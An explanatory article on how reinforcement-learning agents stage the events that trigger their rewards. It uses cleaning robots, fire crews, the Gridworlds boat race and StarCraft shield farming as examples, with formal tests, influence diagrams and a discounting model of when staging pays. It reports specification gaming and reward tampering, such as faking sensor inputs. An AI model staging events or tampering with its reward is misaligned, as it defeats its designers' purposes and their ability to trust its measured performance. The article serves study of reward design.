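# How learning agents stage the events that trigger their rewards

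## Rewards that are paid when something happens

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more common. Designers often tie the reward to an event, such as a robot picking up a can or a program correcting an error. These events depend on earlier conditions, since a program can correct an error only if there is one. An agent with some control over those conditions can learn to bring them about, and it then earns rewards for solving problems it created.

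The usual illustration is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) follows through five research problems about accidents in machine learning. If the robot earns reward for cleaning up messes, it "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". The paper gives this idea one sentence and reports no experiment to support it.

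In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagine an agent scored on how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition, the warning appears in the main text, and the agent instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it all back on the floor and cleans it up again.

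### The parts of an event reward

In the robot example, the *precursor* is the mess, the condition that must hold before the event can occur. The *trigger event* is the cleaning of that mess. The *payment* is the number that the training process issues when it registers the cleaning, and it can be negative, which makes it a penalty. The designer's *purpose* is a clean office. A reward with this structure is an *outcome-triggered reward*.

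The code that computes the reward checks whether the trigger event happened, not whether it served the reward's purpose. The precursor matters only because the event cannot happen without it. Suppose a visitor spills coffee on Monday and the robot mops it up, and on Tuesday the robot knocks the cup over itself and mops that up too. The code registers one cleaned mess each day and gives the same reward, because its inputs don't include how the coffee was spilled.

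The number of messes a robot cleans is a fair measure of how much it helps the office, as long as people make all the messes. A robot that has cleaned forty has probably done more good than one that has cleaned ten. The count becomes unreliable once the robot's own actions can add to the messes. Amodei and colleagues discuss this kind of failure under the name of Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics that a measure which tracks a goal in ordinary circumstances may stop tracking it when something optimises hard for the measure. Their example is a robot that is rewarded according to how much cleaning fluid it uses, and so pours bleach down the drain.

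People also stage the events that trigger their rewards. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) compares the cleaning robot to a case in colonial Hanoi, where a French programme paid residents for rat tails to try to exterminate rats, and residents began farming them. A live rat was the precursor, and the delivery of a tail was the trigger event. Farming worked because the programme paid for tails on delivery, and a farmed rat's tail looks the same as a wild rat's.

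### How rewards shape an agent

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, describes training as a loop of separate steps. At each step, the agent receives a representation of its environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. Training changes the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation.

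One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its reward is zero on most steps, +1 for each can it collects, and −3 when its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it.

Training does not usually aim at the next reward alone. Its target is the *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later rewards scaled down:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

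Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that arrives one step after the action at time t, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A reward delayed by ten steps keeps about 90 per cent of its value when γ = 0.99 and about 35 per cent when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

*Credit assignment* is the process by which training attributes a reward to earlier actions. It is hard when a long time passes between an action and its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, describes this problem in the video game Pokémon Red. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward such as a badge. Walking out of a town into a forest earns nothing at the time, though rewards many hours later depend on it.

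The cleaning robot gets no reward when it makes a spill. The spill can gain value only through the return, which credits it with part of the reward for the later cleaning. Whether the robot comes out ahead depends on the delay, the effort involved and what else it could have done with the time.

Whether a robot can stage the events that trigger its reward also depends on what it is able to do. The can-collecting robot in the textbook chooses between searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring it one and going back to its charger. None of these actions puts a can on the floor, so it cannot create more cans to collect, even though its +1 per can has the same structure as a reward for each mess cleaned up. If it could also drop a can and pick it up again, it could earn the same reward repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about games. A reward for collecting items along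 a path can get an agent to follow the path, but if the items reappear after collection, the agent may stay in one place and collect them forever. The reward function looks equally harmless whether or not the items reappear, so a designer has to examine the environment along with it.

### Events and lasting states

The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* remedies the problem of its dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner by awarding one point for each clean square at each time step. The agent then earns points for as long as a square stays clean, with no bonus for the act of cleaning. In the chapter's two-square world, an agent that keeps both squares clean earns two points a step. If it dumps dirt on one of them, it earns only one point a step until it cleans that square again, so the cycle can only lose points. The chapter's general advice is to base the performance measure on what one wants in the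 environment rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises rewarding a chess program for winning and not for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might find a way to make them and still lose the game.

One decent reason designers still reward intermediate events is that events are easy to detect. Russell and Norvig concede that weighing the dirt is simpler than checking how clean the floor is, though cleanliness is what one really wants to measure. Each cleaning happens at one place and time and makes the bin heavier, whereas rewarding a clean floor requires someone or something to inspect the whole floor repeatedly. Inspection also has a loophole. In another version of the robot story, Amodei and colleagues have the robot earn its reward for not seeing any messes, so it may simply close its eyes. Rewarding a lasting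 state removes the incentive to make messes only if the robot cannot corrupt the measurement of that state.

The other reason is that a learner needs frequent signals. The dungeon game NetHack has a clear final goal, "Ascension", which means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily detect Ascension, but Dharna and colleagues explain that it happens so rarely that rewarding it alone gives no usable training signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game score, which goes up when the agent kills monsters, collects gold or descends. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents learned to camp in the early levels and repeatedly kill monsters there.

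A NetHack agent would learn almost nothing if its designer followed the advice about chess and rewarded only final success. The need for frequent signals is a reason to reward more than final success, but not a reason to prefer events to lasting states, since a reward for a state can arrive at every step. Events have the advantage of being easier to detect. A program can count dead monsters far more easily than it can judge how close a player is to Ascension.

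### Specification gaming

Researchers classify the cleaning robot's trick as *specification gaming*, also known as *reward hacking*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which in these cases has worked as intended.

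Staging is one particular part of this broad category. In the main example that Krakovna and colleagues use, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which met the designers' description of the rewarded outcome without stacking anything, because that description was too loose. By contrast, the description is adequate when a cleaning robot spills coffee and mops it up. The robot cleaned a real mess, but it had also caused that mess.

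Staging an event is a form of reward gaming. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the sources of reward hacking into *reward gaming*, where the agent exploits a flaw in how the designer specified the reward, and *reward tampering*, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A robot that edits its own mess counter is tampering, but one that spills coffee is gaming the reward because it leaves the counter working and gives it accurate data.

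The simplest working example of such a loophole is probably the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. A boat moves around a square track, losing 1 for every step and earning 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designer wants fast laps. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrow tiles, for a total reward of 12 − 8 = 4. But the boat can earn the same 4 in eight steps by backing off a single arrow tile and driving onto it again four times. Stepping back restores the precursor, a boat just behind an arrow, and stepping forward is the trigger event. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reuses this environment and keeps a separate score for net progress around the track, which the agent never receives. Going back and forth on one tile leaves that score at zero, though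 the boat still earns 3 each time it re-enters the tile.

Staging here means bringing about a precursor or a trigger event because a reward follows. The behavior has no settled name. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as synonyms of reward hacking or closely related terms, but none of these refers specifically to staged events. Writers on economic policy would call this a perverse incentive, a term that covers the Hanoi rats and much else. The closest everyday word is *farming*, which video game players use for repeatedly collecting the same reward.

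Dharna and colleagues apply that word to a case from StarCraft II, a war game. The designers of a training environment built on the game rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields, and one faction's shields regenerate over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of those designers, recalls that the agents learned to spare such units when they could have destroyed them, let the shields recover and then damage them again. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, an agent did not have to hold back, because the targets it hit for points reappeared on their own. It circled a lagoon, hitting three targets just as they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

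## Responding, anticipating and staging

A cleaning robot rewarded for mopping up messes anticipates a mess when it parks beside the kitchen shortly before lunch, and stages one when it tips a cup of coffee onto the carpet. In both cases it acts before there is anything to clean and soon earns a reward, but it causes the mess only when it tips the cup.

An agent can respond to, anticipate or stage the events that trigger its rewards. *Responding* is acting after a precursor that the agent did not bring about, as when the robot mops up a visitor's spill. *Anticipating* is acting before an event because the agent predicts it, without making it more likely. *Staging* is bringing about the precursor or the trigger event because a reward follows, or because doing so avoids a penalty. All three definitions depend on why the behaviour occurs, which a single episode seldom reveals. If the robot knocks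 over a cup, it could be staging a spill, or its arm could be badly calibrated. To tell which, one has to ask how the robot would behave if the world were slightly different.

### Three tests

The *prediction test* removes the agent's basis for expecting the event. If the robot can't predict when or where people will spill things, it has no reason to park by the kitchen. It would still mop up a spill it found, and it could still tip over a cup, since that doesn't require predicting other people's accidents.

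In the *reward-removal test*, the designer stops rewarding the event and changes nothing else. Responding, anticipating and staging all stop if the reward was sustaining them. The test helps rule out accidents, since a cleaning robot with a faulty arm keeps hitting cups whether or not cleaning is rewarded.

The *influence test* cuts the link between the agent's behaviour and the precursor. For example, if the cups are glued to the desks, the robot can swing its arm but cannot spill anything. The robot still mops and parks as before, because people still make messes, but swinging at cups no longer serves a purpose.

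| Behaviour | If the robot cannot predict messes | If cleaning earns nothing | If the robot cannot cause messes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mopping up a visitor's spill (responding) | continues | stops | continues |
| Parking by the kitchen before lunch (anticipating) | stops | stops | continues |
| Swinging at a cup to spill it (staging) | continues | stops | stops |
| Hitting cups with a faulty arm (accident) | continues | continues | continues |

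The influence test has to be applied to the event the designer took as given, which is not always the trigger event. When a robot mops up a visitor's coffee, the cleaning is a trigger event because a reward follows, but bringing it about is the robot's job. The designer took the supply of messes as given, so the test applies to the mess rather than the cleaning. For a guard who earns a bonus for every genuine alarm, the test applies to the alarm, which is itself the trigger event.

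The three tests compare the policies that training would produce in two different worlds, because a policy that has finished training may not adapt to a change. If someone glues down the cups around a trained robot whose policy no longer adapts, it may swing at them indefinitely. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) separates changes made before a policy is chosen, which the policy can take into account, from changes made afterwards, which it cannot. In the paper's example, someone alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, but designers who had known about the alteration would have built a different thermostat. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The thermostat alone does not meet this definition, and a trained policy generally doesn't either,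 but the policy together with its training process does.

A variable can predict an event without causing it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Causal Machine Learning* with a farmer's sprinkler, whose use depends on the season. Observing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes gives the farmer information about the season, and so about the rain, but setting it to run for ten minutes gives none.

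An agent can anticipate an event from anything that reliably correlates with it, but it can stage the event only by doing something that causes it. Suppose office staff put a water jug on the meeting table whenever visitors are due, so that jugs reliably precede spills. A robot that moves closer when it sees the jug successfully anticipates a spill. If the robot puts the jug out itself, no visitors come, so nobody spills anything.

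### The same relations in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises when an agent has reason to respond to something and when it has reason to control it. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, which have nodes for the agent's decision, its *utility* (the quantity it maximises, here the payment) and everything else that matters. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and all other arrows show causal influence.

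The framework handles a single decision, which here is the robot's choice of action at nine o'clock. The robot's later behavior is a fixed routine of mopping up whatever it finds at ten. Arrows lead into the decision from a spill already on the floor at nine and from the meeting calendar, because the robot can see both. Arrows lead to the ten o'clock mess from the calendar, because meetings produce spills, and from the decision, because the robot could tip over a cup. The nine o'clock spill, the decision and the ten o'clock mess all have arrows to the number of cleanings, which has an arrow to the payment.

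A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change in the variable would change the decision. A diagram makes this possible if a chain of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision after we remove the arrows into the decision from observations that carry no useful information about utility. Both the nine o'clock spill and the calendar meet this condition. The formalism uses one concept for both, but acting on the spill is responding, because the spill is a precursor that already exists, while acting on the calendar is anticipating, because the calendar only predicts a precursor.

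*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the condition with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. The number of graduate students in the class is known in advance and bears on the decision, so it has a response incentive. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper are also known, but they have no response incentive because they are irrelevant. Student illness is relevant, but it has no response incentive because the lecturer can't know about it in time. The prediction test is designed to create this last situation.

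Staging corresponds to an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when the agent's influence over a variable matters to its utility. Everitt and colleagues define it by a comparison:

E[U(X_d) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

The right side is the utility the agent expects under its optimal policy. The left side is the same except that the variable X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some action d instead. There is an instrumental control incentive if the two sides differ for every optimal policy. Suppose a robot gains 1 unit of utility for cleaning a mess and loses 0.2 for the battery it uses to swing its arm, and its best option is to tip over a cup. It expects a utility of 0.8. If it still swung its arm but the floor were as clean as if it had left the cup alone, its utility would be −0.2, so its influence over the mess matters.

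In the diagram, the corresponding condition is a chain of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to utility. The ten o'clock mess lies on such a chain, but the nine o'clock spill does not, because no arrow runs from the decision back to it. Carey and colleagues introduced this restriction because an earlier definition counted everything the agent would benefit from controlling, including things it could not influence. For example, a chess program would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, but this has no effect on how it plays if none of its moves can bring about the resignation.

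An instrumental control incentive is necessary for staging but not sufficient. A robot that earns a point for every square that stays clean has the same chain of arrows, from its action through the mess to the reward, and its influence over messes also affects its reward, but it gains by preventing them. The ≠ sign covers both directions, so one has to check separately whether more messes mean more reward. A diagram also contains no quantities, so it cannot show how strong one incentive is compared with another, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A missing chain rules out the incentive whatever the quantities are, but a complete chain shows only that some quantities would produce it.

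### The fire crew

Fire crews are a harder test of these definitions than cleaning robots, because much of a crew's proper work happens before a fire starts. If a town pays its crew for each fire it puts out, the fire is the precursor and putting it out is the trigger event.

**Sharpening axes** is anticipating, because a fire crew with no expectation of fire would let its axes go blunt, though it would still fight a fire in front of it. A crew that cannot predict when or where the next fire will break out still expects one and keeps its axes sharp, so the prediction test must remove the expectation of fire altogether. Sharp axes do not start fires, so sharpening them is not staging under the influence test.

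Waiting where fires are common is also anticipating, and it depends on a more specific prediction, because the crew would stop once fires were equally common in every valley. But suppose the crew parks its engine on dry grass there and the hot exhaust sets the grass alight. Fitting a guard to the exhaust would prevent these fires and show whether the crew had been staging them. If the crew kept parking there, it was anticipating, and the grass fires were accidents. If it moved its engine to somewhere with fewer natural fires and fewer flies, it had been staging the grass fires by parking there to start them.

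A fire crew that lights a fire to collect the fee for putting it out is staging under any definition. Crews also sometimes burn a strip of land to deprive an approaching wildfire of fuel. This isn't staging, even if the town's clerk pays them for an extra fire, because a conscientious crew would burn the strip without the fee. Arson that a firefighter commits for the thrill isn't staging either, because the firefighter would still do it if the fee stopped.

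Whether **letting a small fire grow** counts as staging depends on how the town pays the fire crew. If the town pays a flat fee per fire, the crew gains nothing by waiting. If the fee rises with the area burned, a large fire is the precursor for the higher fee, and the crew can bring one about by waiting. That crew responded to the small fire and staged the large one. To test for staging, the town can pay the same for both and see whether the crew now puts the fire out at once. If the crew still waits, perhaps for a second engine, it was letting the fire grow for safety reasons. The StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields recover were staging, like the crew that waits for the higher fee.

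Whether **neglecting prevention** counts as staging is disputed. Suppose an afternoon of clearing brush prevents one fire on average, and the crew earns 5 per fire after expenses. The town offers 2 for the work, and the crew declines. It would accept if fires paid nothing or if clearing had no effect on them. Both tests give the same result as for arson, so the neglect is staging by omission.

Now suppose that the town pays nothing for clearing, and the crew counts the effort as a loss of 1. The crew again leaves the brush alone. This time it would do so even if fires paid nothing, and even if clearing had no effect on them, because it has no reason to take on unpaid work. By the tests, this is ordinary neglect. A taxpayer might still doubt that verdict, since the crew collects 5 for each fire it failed to prevent. But the tests detect a reason only if it makes a difference to what the crew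 does, and here laziness alone would have been enough to keep the crew from clearing the brush.

People also disagree about whether an omission can cause anything. The town's gardening club didn't clear the brush either, and it would be odd to say the club caused the fires. A common answer is to count an omission as a cause only when someone was supposed to act, but then whether the crew staged the fires depends on its contract. If prevention is the forestry department's job, the crew didn't stage the fires by declining to do it.

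Influence diagrams avoid this by treating inaction as one of the available options. The decision whether to clear has an arrow to the number of fires, whichever option the crew takes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a formal study of intention, does the same with a robotic surgeon that can operate or withhold surgery, where withholding is an action with its own outcome. This seems the better convention for trained agents. An agent that waits for a step has selected waiting from its list of actions, and training credits that choice with later rewards as it would any other. The drawback is that any failure to prevent a rewarded event becomes a candidate for staging, which leaves only the payment and influence tests to sort the candidates.

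### Staging and tampering

A crew could also collect its fee without a fire, by filing a false report or altering the town's ledger. Both would be reward tampering, not reward gaming. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for instance by changing its source code or the feedback that trains it, or with the function's input, so that the reward rests on false information about the world. One of the paper's hypothetical examples of input tampering is a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving.

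A staged event really happens, so the agent's action affects the reward by the route the designer intended: the action changes the state of the world, which changes what the reward function observes, which changes the reward. Tampering changes one of the links in that route. Everitt and colleagues model it in a small grid world where an agent earns reward for the diamonds it appears to have pushed into a goal area. By visiting a certain tile, the agent can add fake diamonds to its field of view and collect the maximum reward without moving any real ones.

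The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because a camera facing a photograph of a diamond is working normally and shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by how the observation relates to the features that matter to the task, not to the world as a whole. The photograph counts as tampering because it looks like a diamond to the camera without being one.

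A cleaning robot could raise the same difficulty by sticking a brown decal on the carpet and peeling it off again. The robot has staged a real cleaning if the designer counts a decal as a mess, but it has produced a false sensor reading if the designer means only dirt. We can't tell which from the robot's movements, however closely we describe them. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues point out that to define tampering with the reward function, someone must first specify which part of the environment counts as that function and under what conditions it is supposed to be valid.

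*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests that reward gaming calls for a more accurate reward model, while tampering may call for more secure software, hardware and feedback. If a robot tips over cups so that it can be rewarded for cleaning up, securing its mess counter would not stop it. Neither would a sharper camera that only confirmed there had been a mess and it was now gone.

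### Does staging require intention?

The words "because a reward follows" in the definition of staging can be read causally or intentionally. On the causal reading, the behaviour only has to exist because reward followed it in training. On the intentional reading, the agent must represent the reward and act to get it.

The causal reading fits how these systems are made. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them, so it makes sense to look for the reason for their behavior in their training. A learner with no foresight can come to stage events through trial and error. In their work on tampering, Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit such opportunities, and quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". An office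 manager has the same spilled coffee to deal with whether or not the agent understood what it was doing.

A reward can produce a behaviour that is not aimed at the rewarded thing. In the video game CoinRun, the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the end of the level. An agent trained with coins in many places did go to them. Ward and colleagues conclude that the first agent did not intend to get the coin, even though the coin was the source of its reward. Similarly, a robot might learn to swing at cups because spills led to rewards, without keeping track of spills.

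Critics of the causal reading can object that it covers too much. Imagine a robot whose arm starts out clumsy, and whose training never corrects this because spills lead to reward. Trained without that reward, it would have learned to hold its arm steady. The robot therefore counts as staging the spills, but the word seems out of place because nothing in the robot links spills to reward. The reply is that the designer has the same problem as with a scheming robot. The spills persist because of the reward and will stop if they no longer lead to it. The objection is a reason to question the word "staging", but not to treat the two robots as different cases.

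The case for the intentional reading starts from a precise definition of intention. According to Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Bob would not light the fire if he were sure of the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

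The robot that expects 0.8 from tipping over a cup meets this definition. If the mess were guaranteed anyway, leaving the cup alone would be worth 1, because the robot would save battery power. It therefore intends the mess as a means to the reward. Intention depends on the agent's own beliefs about the world, so a robot that did not know that swinging its arm causes spills could not intend them.

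Surprisingly, the intention test is more inclusive than the causal test for the fire crew that declines unpaid clearing work. Ward and colleagues allow for several reasons at once by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good. Neglect is worth 5 to the crew, and clearing is worth −1. If the fire were guaranteed, clearing would be worth 4, and if the saved effort were guaranteed as well, it would be worth 5. Neither outcome is enough by itself, so the crew intends both, provided it knows that clearing prevents fires. The payment test clears the crew because it would have behaved the same way without the fee. The intention test does not, because the fee adds to the value of neglect, so this definition supports the suspicious taxpayer.

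A better reason to care about intention is that it affects what happens after someone closes the loophole. If the designer glues down the cups, a robot that merely has a habit of swinging at them is harmless, but a robot that represents the reward and can plan may turn to the waste bins. The two robots look the same until the cups are glued down, so the designer would want to know beforehand which kind it is.

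An agent's picture of the world is hard to inspect directly, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of their definition, which tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is already guaranteed. They prove that this matches the original definition if the agent would choose optimally after every such change, and would switch policies only for a strict gain. Real systems meet those conditions approximately at best. In one of their trials, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But besides fixing that outcome, the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and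 being harmless.

The causal reading of staging is better for deciding whether a reward is badly designed. It covers every case in which the reward keeps the agent producing the events that trigger it, and designers can fix the reward without first establishing what the agent represents. Intention is better treated as an additional property that only some staging agents have. It affects how they will adapt when the reward or the environment changes, and whether they are likely to conceal what they do.

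## When staging an event pays

An influence diagram can show that a robot's spills lead to its reward, but not whether that reward outweighs what the robot loses by spilling. That depends on the size of the reward, how often messes appear on their own and how heavily training discounts later rewards. A model of an office with only two states, clean and dirty, is enough to work out how these quantities trade off.

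### The two-state office

When the floor is dirty, the robot mops it, which takes one step, earns R = 5 and leaves the floor clean. When the floor is clean, the robot can wait or spill. Waiting has no penalty, and with probability p = 0.1 someone else makes a mess by the next step. Spilling has a penalty of c = 1 and always makes the floor dirty. The penalty covers only what the reward function counts, such as battery use. It includes carpet damage only if the designer added that to the reward function.

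This is a small *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Such a process has a best policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, so we need only compare a robot that spills whenever the floor is clean with one that always waits. Both mop a dirty floor at once, because a delay would only discount the reward.

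Let V_spill be the return that the spilling robot expects from a clean floor. It pays c now, earns R one step later, and after two steps has a clean floor again:

V_spill = −c + γR + γ²V_spill

V_spill = (γR − c) / (1 − γ²)

The waiting robot finds a mess after one step with probability p. It then earns R and has a clean floor a step later. Otherwise it goes on waiting:

V_wait = γ[p(R + γV_wait) + (1 − p)V_wait]

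V_wait = γpR / ((1 − γ)(1 + γp))

Because 1 − γ² equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ), both denominators contain 1 − γ, which drops out of the comparison. Spilling is better when

(γR − c)(1 + γp) > γpR(1 + γ)

Multiplying out puts γ²pR on both sides. Removing it and collecting the terms in γ gives

γ[(1 − p)R − pc] > c

γ > c / ((1 − p)R − pc)

The last step assumes that the bracket is positive. If it isn't, the agent never gains by spilling. With the numbers above, the threshold is 1 / (4.5 − 0.1), or about 0.23.

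If messes never appeared by themselves, the threshold would be c/R = 0.2, where the discounted reward equals the cost of the spill. It is slightly higher here because one time in ten a mess would have appeared without the robot spilling anything.

Designers commonly choose discount factors of 0.9 or 0.99, far above this threshold. At γ = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.12 and spilling is worth 0. At γ = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.48 and spilling 2.0, and at γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 4.1 and spilling 18.4.

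As γ approaches 1, delay stops mattering and the average reward per step is easier to compare. The spilling robot earns 5 − 1 = 4 every two steps, or 2.0 a step. The waiting robot waits ten steps on average for a mess and then spends one step mopping it, so it earns 5/11, or about 0.45 a step. The spilling robot earns more than four times as much, but its floor is dirty half the time, compared with one step in eleven for the waiting robot.

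### What the payment, the cost and the rate of messes each do

The table changes one quantity at a time and leaves the other two at their original values.

| Values | Spilling pays when γ exceeds | Average per step, spilling | Average per step, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 5, c = 1, p = 0.1 | 0.23 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| R = 10 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| R = 2 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| c = 3 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
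| p = 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| p = 0.7 | never | 2.0 | 2.06 |

Staging becomes less attractive as the penalty for a spill rises relative to the reward for mopping it up, and only the ratio of the two matters. If messes occur naturally at one step in ten, spilling isn't worthwhile at any discount factor once the penalty exceeds about 82 per cent of the reward. A designer could pass that threshold by cutting the reward, R, to 1.2. The robot would still mop up every natural mess, since mopping carries no penalty in this model, but it would have no reason to make more. However, tipping over a cup is easy, and if the reward function gives it almost no penalty, R must also be close to zero to prevent deliberate spills.

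Staging becomes more attractive as p falls, because a robot that waits for rare messes earns so little. In an office where people spill something at one step in a hundred, the spilling robot earns about forty times as much as the waiting one. If they spill something at seven steps in ten, the robot earns more by waiting, because staging would usually mean giving something up to make a mess that was about to appear anyway. A reward for handling rare emergencies therefore gives a stronger reason to stage them than the same reward for handling everyday ones, provided that staging requires the same sacrifice in both cases.

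The model leaves out anything else the robot might do with its time. Suppose it can polish windows while the floor is clean and earns a reward of w for each step of polishing. Near γ = 1, a robot that polishes instead of spilling coffee averages (w + pR)/(1 + p) per step. This exceeds the spilling robot's 2.0 when w is greater than 1.7, so the robot then has no reason to spill coffee.

It also assumes that the reward arrives one step after the spill. Suppose instead that it arrives k steps after the spill and that no messes appear naturally. Each spill is then worth making if γᵏR exceeds c. With R = 5 and c = 1, this holds for delays of up to 15 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 160 steps at γ = 0.99. These calculations compare finished policies, so they don't establish whether a learner would discover such a delayed reward by trial and error.

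### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

The spilling robot gains reward overall because the reward function adds 5 for going from dirty to clean and subtracts only 1 for going back. In the 1990s, researchers found the same imbalance in bonuses they had added to a task's main reward to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each circle took the agent away from the goal without penalty and let it earn more reward on the way back.

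In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short chain of states. Each move along the chain has a reward of −1, and the last step, into the goal, has a reward of 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting, it can collect more than 100 by repeating this often enough, without ever reaching the goal.

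Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) attribute the bicycle's circling to a different bonus, for keeping its balance. An agent with that bonus might circle because turning towards the goal risks a fall, while staying upright keeps earning the bonus. This could happen, but Randløv and Alstrøm explained their agent's behaviour differently. Circling for that reason would not be staging either, because the agent would be prolonging a rewarded state rather than restoring the conditions for a rewarded event.

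The slides also describe a robot soccer player whose main reward is for scoring goals. The designer adds a reward for getting the ball, and the accumulated reward for touching it outweighs the reward for scoring. The robot can collect the added reward repeatedly just by losing contact with the ball and touching it again. This is a classroom example, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle case, which the bicycle's designers reported themselves.

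An obvious fix, giving each bonus only once, limits staging but may not prevent it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, points out that a one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate but can still change which course of action the agent prefers. If the cleaning robot earns 5 for its first mess and nothing afterwards, then at γ = 0.9 spilling straight away is worth 3.5 and waiting for a natural mess is worth about 2.4, so the robot still stages one mess.

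### The potential-based bonus

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can stand for how promising the state is. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns, on top of the main reward, a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state of higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back brings a corresponding penalty. This is simplest in Klassen's chain, which has no discounting. If its states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still gains 3 but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back gives a total reward of -2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

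With discounting, one can follow the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, scaling each by its delay:

first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second step adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on along the path. After N steps, only two terms remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term with γᴺ shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded and the process never ends. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

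The usual proof uses the *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of an action through the value of whatever comes next. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where R now stands for the main reward on that step and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

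Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

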